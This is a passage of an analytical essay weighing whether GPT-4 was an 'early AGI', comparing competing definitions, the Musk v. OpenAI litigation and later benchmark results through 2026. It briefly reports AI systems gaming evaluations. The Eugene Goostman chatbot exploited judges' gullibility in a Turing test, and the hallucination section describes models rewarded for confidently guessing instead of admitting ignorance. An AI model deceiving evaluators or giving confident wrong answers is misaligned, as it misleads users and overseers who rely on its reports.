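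### Lower-case AGI and the calculator

Bubeck's lower-case version of AGI avoids part of this difficulty because it is close to Gottfredson's list without the abilities GPT-4 was worst at. In his interview he described general intelligence as the ability to understand any topic, reason about it, use tools and interact with people. He thought GPT-4 would qualify as upper-case AGI if it had lasting memory and could learn more easily. He didn't include planning among the missing essentials, although he had called it a very serious limitation earlier in the same interview and the paper's definition of AGI includes it.

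GPT-4 doesn't form lasting memories from its conversations, and in this respect it resembles a person with severe amnesia. Such a person may reason well, and nobody would call them unintelligent. But they may also be unable to learn a new job or live alone, which people would expect of a general intelligence. The comparison supports calling GPT-4 intelligent more than it supports calling it general.

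Gottfredson's list gives a way to test Marcus's objection that a calculator or Siri might equally count as an early, incomplete AGI. A calculator solves one kind of problem and has none of the other abilities, while GPT-4 had at least a little of six of the seven. If an early AGI had to show some degree of most of the abilities, GPT-4 would qualify and a calculator would not, so the calculator example isn't an objection to every possible rule. But Marcus was right that the team gave no such rule, and without one a reader can't tell how much a system may lack and still count as an early AGI.

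"Early" also suggests that later, more complete versions will grow out of this one. Nobody could have checked that in March 2023.

### Work, goals and new skills

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that work with a high degree of independence and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". GPT-4 fell far short of this. Baum and Villasenor list the ten most common jobs in the United States in March 2023. Most of them, including cashier, janitor, construction worker and server, require manual work. OpenAI may have meant only desk work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. GPT-4 would still have fallen short, because it needed a user's instructions and, as Bubeck said, passing the mock interviews didn't make it an engineer.

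The charter's definition has the advantage that economists can measure work. However, people might not let a system do a job it is capable of, for legal or social reasons, and some valuable abilities have no clear price. Bender and Hanna add that OpenAI lets its board decide when the company has reached AGI.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. An environment here is any situation a computer could simulate in which an agent acts and receives rewards. The agent's score is

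Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. The sum runs over all such environments, and simple ones count for more.

Suppose the shortest program for one environment is three bits long and for another five bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that is perfect in the first and useless in the second gets four times the score of an agent with the opposite abilities. But program lengths depend on the programming language. If the two lengths were swapped in a different language, the second agent would get four times the score of the first. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) argues more generally that a suitable choice of language can make any agent optimal.

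Nobody can calculate GPT-4's score, because no method can find the shortest program for every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI using the score, which it calls hypothetical. The formula also has no pass mark, so it can't be used to decide when a system becomes an AGI. It does suggest that GPT-4 would lose points in environments that take longer than one session to master.

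Bubeck rejected the whole approach, saying that universality and optimality "are completely irrelevant to intelligence" because people are neither universal nor optimal, and a small change in their surroundings can confuse them for a week. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an AGI to master every environment. It has less force against Legg and Hutter, because people would score below the maximum on their scale.

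The AI researcher François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system generalises and acquires new skills, rather than by the breadth of its skills. If two players reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, on his view the first is more intelligent. GPT-4 had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its exam results are weak evidence of this kind of efficiency. It also decoded familiar ciphers far better than unfamiliar ones that worked the same way. By this standard GPT-4 was knowledgeable but not very intelligent, although a fair measurement would have to include what it could learn from a few examples within a session.

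### A scale that begins with "Emerging AGI"

Legg was also one of the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed a graded scale in November 2023. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on performance and generality. A Level 1, or "Emerging", system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Level 2, or "Competent", system at least matches the median skilled adult. Levels 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. For English writing, for instance, skilled adults are those who are fluent and literate in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and the scale excludes physical tasks.

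"Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its competitors at Level 1. These systems were competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. The Decoder puts GPT-4 specifically at the same level.

This scale separates GPT-4 from Marcus's examples by breadth, a distinction the Microsoft team needed and didn't draw. It puts a calculator at Level 0, which isn't AI at all. Siri is competent but narrow, and a 1970s program that moved toy blocks on command is also narrow, at Level 1.

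The label for Level 1 is "Emerging AGI", which sounds much like "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI. But Morris and colleagues also wrote that many existing definitions of AGI fit Level 2, which no public system had reached, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Level 4. A reader can therefore cite the same table to argue either that GPT-4 was a kind of AGI or that AGI didn't exist. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* wrongly reports that Morris and colleagues denied current systems any level of AGI, which is an easy mistake to make with such labels.

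The placement was arguably generous. Morris and colleagues regard learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality. GPT-4 learned nothing lasting, and it seemed unable to judge which questions were hard for it. Morris and colleagues also called their placements approximate, because they had no set of test tasks and hadn't decided what share of the tasks a system must pass. In a later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers set out to list the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

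### A score of 27%

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already published such a list, with scores, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted psychological tests for people and grouped them under ten abilities, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 would be AGI.

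| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The version of GPT-4 that was scored worked only with text, like Microsoft's early copy. Vision and hearing account for 20 points on the test, and working-memory tasks that use pictures and sounds account for another eight. Without those 28 points, GPT-4's score would be 27 out of 72, or about 38%. Its lack of vision and hearing therefore explains part of the low total, but it would still have scored well below an educated adult on a purely verbal test.

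The zero for reasoning is harder to accept. It covers deduction, induction, planning, adapting to unstated rules, and theory of mind, where Strachan and colleagues found GPT-4 equal or superior to people on most of their main tests. One of Hendrycks's sample questions describes a shopper who picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside. To realise that she probably doesn't know about the mould, a model has to consider what she can see, and GPT-4 was bad at that. But theory of mind is worth only two points, which leaves little room to record partial success. The zero means that GPT-4 fell short of the standard, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't reason at all.

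*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing the ten areas in advance, so that nobody can pass a system by choosing the subjects it is good at. The Microsoft team had no such safeguard. The same review criticizes the definition for not settling whether an answer counts if the model needed a helpful prompt. This would have mattered a great deal for GPT-4, whose arithmetic score could go from very poor to nearly perfect when it was asked to write out its steps.

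The equal weights are also open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that earns nine points for speed and none for storing memories, and asks whether anything that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. If lasting memory is essential, speed should not make up for its absence in the total. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 would then qualify as generally intelligent, whatever their other abilities.

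Two of the three psychologists the theory is named after, Cattell and Carroll, signed Gottfredson's statement in 1994. Anyone who rejects the Microsoft team's definition because of its origins would have to ask the same questions about this one. Marcus, who had called the Microsoft claim silly, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. He still denies that AGI exists, but he has endorsed a scale on which GPT-4 scored more than a quarter of the points.

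### The argument that AGI had already arrived

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further than the Microsoft team, arguing that GPT-4 and similar models were already AGIs, rather than early or incomplete versions. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the key property. These models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text and pick up a task from a few examples or none.

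Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that a system must also do its tasks well. They wouldn't count a model as sufficiently general if it can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct. This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage.

Breadth is weak evidence of general intelligence if a model often fails at the tasks it attempts. However, nobody had set a standard for how reliable a model must be to qualify, and people are unreliable too.

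The argument returned in early 2026, this time about newer systems. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They argued that machines already had general intelligence "by reasonable standards", if people compared them fairly with humans and did not favour the human form of intelligence. A fair comparison, for example, would not require an AI to be perfect, since no person is. Bubeck had made the same point about universality.

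Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the commentary had changed the meaning of AGI. The term, they wrote, originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and success on tests doesn't establish that. Companies can train models on the tests or on similar material. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly exploited the judges' gullibility to pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

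Quattrociocchi and colleagues oversimplify the history of the term "artificial general intelligence." Morris and colleagues trace it to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technology, which described systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The idea therefore included practical work from the beginning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite *A Definition of AGI* in support, though its score comes from a large collection of tests.

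They are more convincing when they distinguish an answer from the way a system reaches it. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly. In another study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. A user who trusted the models because of that agreement would be misled in those cases.

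Two of their other arguments are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that estimate depends on how widely firms will use AI as well as on what it can do. They also discount solutions to Erdős problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. The unit-distance result is hard to dismiss that way, and as Bubeck said, nobody knows how far recombination can go.

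These arguments do not show that GPT-4 was already an AGI. The Nature commentary drew on evidence from 2026, and the results of later models are not evidence about GPT-4, which still failed most of the hard programming problems and planning puzzles.

### One record, several verdicts

Whether GPT-4 counts as an early AGI based on the ten ability scores from Hendrycks and colleagues depends on the rule for combining them. GPT-4 scored above zero on six of the ten abilities, so it qualifies if an early AGI needs only some skill in most areas. It earned at least half the points on just two, general knowledge and reading and writing, so it fails if the rule is half marks in most areas. It also fails any rule that requires a score above zero in every area.

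The published standards differ in the same way.

| Standard | What it measures | GPT-4's place |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft team's definition of AGI | Broad abilities at human level, including planning and learning | Falls short |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Falls far short |
| Legg and Hutter | Goals achieved across environments | No score available, and no pass mark |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Probably low |
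| Morris and colleagues | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Level 1, "Emerging AGI" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human mental abilities | 27% |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Range of topics and tasks | Already an AGI |

Bubeck and Marcus disagree partly about what GPT-4 could do and partly about what "AGI" means. If they knew how GPT-4 would answer every possible question, and agreed on all of it, any remaining disagreement about whether it was an early AGI would be about the meaning of the term. The dispute over whether AGI requires lasting memory is also about meaning, because both men accept that GPT-4 had none.

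They would also have had factual disagreements that evidence could settle. Bubeck and Marcus might well have predicted different results on how often GPT-4 solves problems it can't have seen, whether it can still solve a familiar puzzle that someone has disguised, and whether a good answer to one question makes a good answer to a similar one likely. Later experiments answered many of these questions. The argument about pigeons is also partly factual, because a system that reaches the right answers by an unusual route should fail in unusual places, and testers can look for those failures.

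Some of the confusion comes from assuming that AGI must have a single threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common view that ranks all minds on one scale, with narrow AI below people and AGI at about their level. GPT-4 has no obvious place on that scale because it had more legal knowledge than most people but was worse than a child at retaining information from the day before. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it was reached.

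Part of the dispute is verbal, but it still matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence" is both a description and a term of praise, so anyone who defines it also decides which abilities are worth having. The definition in OpenAI's charter emphasises paid work. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, whereas Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should have to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Bubeck saw no problem with a general intelligence that exists only in the digital world. A company that builds chatbots and a person who needs help in the kitchen may reasonably disagree about whether general intelligence requires physical abilities, and more tests of GPT-4 would not settle the disagreement.

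## What became of the claim after 2023

Elon Musk's lawyers quoted the paper in court less than a year after Microsoft's researchers released it. Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 February 2024. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he had given OpenAI $38 million, and he accused Altman of abandoning its mission for profit. Musk had also started a competing company, xAI. Although most of the case was unrelated to GPT-4's abilities, one argument depended on whether the model was an AGI.

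### Outside the licence

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained exclusive rights to its models the next year. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had said this licence would expire once OpenAI achieved AGI. If GPT-4 was already an AGI, Microsoft had no right to the model, which it had built into its search engine and office software.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman* reprints part of the complaint. Musk's lawyers alleged that GPT-4 was "an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside the licence. As support, they quoted the sentence in which Microsoft's own researchers called the model an early, incomplete version of AGI. They made the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a client believes but can't confirm at first hand.

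The quotation is poor support for the allegation. The researchers had called GPT-4 "incomplete", and it fell short of their own definition of AGI. Their opinion also had no force under the contract, which left OpenAI's board to decide whether a system was AGI.

Musk's lawyers argued that the board was no longer fit to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors left. The lawyers alleged that Altman had picked the new directors with Microsoft's blessing, and that they lacked the expertise to recognise an AGI. The worry was reasonable, since Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would have lost its licence if the board had declared AGI, but it was not evidence that GPT-4 was an AGI.

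The lawyers also described GPT-4 as better at reasoning than the average person. The Decoder objected that reasoning was GPT-4's weakness, as results on the GAIA benchmark showed. GAIA consists of practical research questions for an AI assistant. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 answered 15%, even with extra software tools.

The licence is a reason to doubt that the Microsoft paper was simply an advertisement. If OpenAI's board had gone further than the researchers and called GPT-4 AGI without the word "incomplete", Microsoft would have lost its rights to the model.

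Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 without explanation and filed a new one in federal court that August, according to The Decoder's *Musk's new lawsuit against OpenAI argues Microsoft contract is invalid* (2024). In the new *Complaint* (2024), his lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen asked the court to declare the licence void or, failing that, to rule that GPT-4 and its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were AGI. To rule on whether they were AGI, a judge would have had to choose among the competing definitions, and that choice would largely have determined the answer. The lawyers' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists 21 claims, which no longer include a declaration about AGI.

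The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on Musk's allegations (The Decoder, 2026), so the trial settled nothing about GPT-4. Musk announced an appeal.

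### A hundred billion dollars

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected OpenAI and Microsoft's attempts to define it more precisely. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

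This financial definition was measurable, but it had very little to do with intelligence. An unremarkable program with a large market could meet it more easily than one that proved famous theorems but earned little. GPT-4 was far below the threshold.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to the models until AGI arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have needed a definition of AGI, and in February 2026 the companies said that the one in their contract had not changed.

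Microsoft and OpenAI gave up the arrangement on 27 April 2026, the day jury selection began in Musk's case. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that it had. OpenAI executives can now call a model an AGI without putting Microsoft's licence at risk or having to convince a panel.

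### A notebook for GPT-4's successors

In 2023, Bubeck said that GPT-4 kept no memories between sessions, could not easily learn new concepts, invented facts and could not run its own experiments.

OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in February 2024. The system saves notes about a user and adds them to the model's input in later sessions. With good notes, the user in Bubeck's example who invented a software tool would not have to explain it again the next day.

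However, saving a note doesn't change the network's parameters. It works like a notebook for a person with amnesia, which can record an address but not all of a skill learned through practice. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 zero points for storing long-term memories, the same score as GPT-4. They regarded newer models' capacity to read large amounts of text at once as a way of compensating for the missing ability.

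Their standard may be too strict for many purposes. An assistant with complete notes and the ability to search them could do much work that requires memory. But the Microsoft team's definition of AGI included learning from experience, and the gap Bubeck described there had narrowed but not closed.

### The restaurant at gate B3

GPT-4's mistake about the McDonald's at Seattle's airport is easy to prevent if the model can look the restaurant up. But search doesn't remove the tendency to invent an answer, and a model may still misread a page or fail to search when it should.

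Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained part of this tendency in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has no idea which of 20 gates is nearest to a restaurant, a guess still earns a twentieth of a point on average. Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

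OpenAI illustrated the problem with two small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model was slightly more accurate, but the newer one would be much safer for someone relying on its answers.

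The Microsoft team had said that GPT-4 lacked, among other abilities, a reliable sense of when an answer might be wrong. The newer model was better at this, but it still answered about one question in four incorrectly. These questions were chosen to be difficult, so the error rate in ordinary use would be lower.

### Learning the rules of a new game

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs, measure the ability to handle new concepts, which GPT-4 had difficulty with. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In a simple case, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so knowing many facts doesn't help much.

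ARC Prize reported that GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2020 and that GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, scored 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. Chollet and colleagues (2025) then released a harder set, *ARC-AGI-2*, on which o3 scored 3%.

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with interactive games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan how to win. Pressing a button to see whether a door opens is a small experiment, so the games are also relevant to the last item in Bubeck's list. When ARC Prize released them, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

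GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), ARC Prize scored it at 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The testing program sends the model a series of requests during a game, and only the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. In the other setup, a model might work out that red tiles open doors, then lose that reasoning and have to reconstruct it from what it can still see. This loss probably accounts for much of the 37-point difference.

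The standard setup is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions. The adapted setup is a better guide to what Astra can do because it lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as a person taking the test would. Still, Astra depends heavily on its own earlier reasoning, so anyone who uses it through less suitable software may get the weaker performance.

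Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, this is more impressive than the score. However, the comparison counts only moves within the game, not the enormous amount of training beforehand. ARC Prize itself warns that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is an AGI.

These results concern learning during a game. A player who masters a game will usually remember its rules the next day, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for that. A system could therefore do very well on it and still lack the lasting memory that Bubeck thought a full AGI would need.

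### Experiments outside a game

In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search, a computer for running code and robotic laboratory equipment. Given a request in plain English, the system planned and carried out two well-known types of chemical reaction. It also used the equipment's manual to correct an error in its own code.

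This narrows the gap somewhat, because part of what GPT-4 lacked was access to instruments. But carrying out a known reaction is easier than deciding which experiment would settle an open question, and the chemists had built the surrounding system. By 2026, companies routinely tested their models as agents that take an action, observe the result and choose the next one. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through typed commands. Those scores show considerable skill at acting and checking the results, but the model still failed many tasks.

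### How far the scores have moved

GPQA is a useful benchmark for comparing GPT-4 with later models because GPT-4 was tested on it in 2023. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions to be hard even for educated people with web access. GPT-4 scored 39%, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 92%.

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would earn about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is

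k + (1 − k)/4

On that simple assumption, GPT-4 answered about 19% of the questions correctly without guessing and GPT-5.2 about 89%, a larger increase than in the raw scores. Some of the increase may come from contamination, since the questions had been public for two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4: 39% | GPT-5.2: 92% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o: 5% | o3: 76% |
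| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 96% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Leading models in March 2026: under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | No comparable result | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are from November 2026 and come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Models scored close to zero on each new ARC-AGI test at first, so a low score on the latest one has been a poor guide to what models would still be unable to do a year or two later.

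### "The AGI era"

Greg Brockman, who had demonstrated an early GPT-4 to Microsoft's researchers in 2022, was OpenAI's president when it released GPT-6 Astra. He called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him more carefully saying that people might look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "AGI has arrived."

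Brockman's claim was bolder than that of Microsoft's researchers, who had given a working definition of AGI. He had less excuse for leaving the term undefined, since several detailed proposed definitions were available by 2026. The AGI Society, a research association that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold.

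AGI Society compared Astra with proposals going back to Turing's imitation game. It found evidence for several components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. The only evidence it could cite for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

The comparison also shows why one model should not be given credit for another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which a more capable internal model had found. Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it, though it would have been natural to count the proof in Astra's favour. A company may have every ability on someone's list spread across several systems, but generality is supposed to be a property of a single system.

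Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and translating mathematical proofs from prose into a form a computer can check.

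This is a much better reply than Marcus's question about calculators in 2023, because supporters of the claim now know what would count against him. But the standard is very demanding. Three of the ten tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that completed the other seven would still need to do at least one of these to pass. Hardly anyone could pass. Someone who thinks an AGI should match an ordinary educated adult would have good reason to reject the threshold.

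### Old objections and new ones

Critics repeated several complaints from 2023 almost unchanged. They asked what AGI meant, noted that the people announcing it had something to sell, and questioned the testing conditions. Live Science reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. GPT-4's scores had also varied with its prompts, by more than 50 percentage points on one set of block-stacking puzzles.

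The dispute over prompts is partly about what people want a test to measure. If a model succeeds only after an expert has adjusted its instructions for a particular test, the expert deserves some of the credit. But a change that helps with every task, as preserving a model's reasoning might, is closer to giving a person pencil and paper.

Other objections are now much weaker. In 2023 a skeptic could point out that GPT-4 failed at some primary-school sums and simple plans, and that it had proved no new theorem. Reasoning models largely overcame the problems with sums and short plans, and later models proved new theorems. It is still reasonable to suspect memorisation when a model scores well on a public exam, but harder when it solves an open problem or learns an unfamiliar game.

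The remaining objections to Astra are less about particular failures than about reliability, lasting memory and the choice of standard. They are a considerable retreat from the view that GPT-4 was merely retrieving its answers, though not everyone who doubted the Microsoft paper had held that view.

### An early member of the line?

Whether "early" was the right word depends on how much of the later progress came from abilities GPT-4 already had in a weak form rather than from OpenAI's new methods.

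The ARC-AGI results suggest that the new methods mattered more than the earlier improvements. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's models got much better at exams and programming but gained only five percentage points on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles. The large jump came with o3, after OpenAI had begun training models to reason.

In September 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered about half of the hardest GPQA questions correctly and that o1-preview, its first reasoning model, answered 73%. Some of the improvement since GPT-4 came before reasoning models, but the gain with o1-preview was larger.

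The change may not have been a complete break. ARC-AGI counts a puzzle as solved only if the whole grid is right, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed with arithmetic that this type of scoring can hide gradual improvement. GPT-4o may have come closer to the right grids than its score shows.

The other reason is that a reasoning model has to produce some successful attempts before reinforcement learning has anything to reward. GPT-4o, or whatever model OpenAI started from, must already have been able to check a step or abandon a bad idea occasionally, and the training made it do so much more often. GPT-4 did better when testers told it to write out its steps, which suggests that it had some of the same abilities.

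It therefore seems fair to call GPT-4 an ancestor of the models that Brockman and Huang were talking about, but calling it an "early version" exaggerates how much of their ability it already had. And if AGI requires lasting learning from experience, as it did under the Microsoft team's definition, then better reasoning alone would not have been enough to make GPT-4's successors AGI.

OpenAI could in principle test this directly by training the original GPT-4 to reason with current methods and seeing how much of the later progress this reproduces. If the result came close to the models of 2026, GPT-4 would have lacked little except the right training. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the model's parameters. They can also no longer try the simpler experiment of giving the public GPT-4 new problems with generous hints, because OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in 2025 and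 from its service for developers on 23 October 2026.
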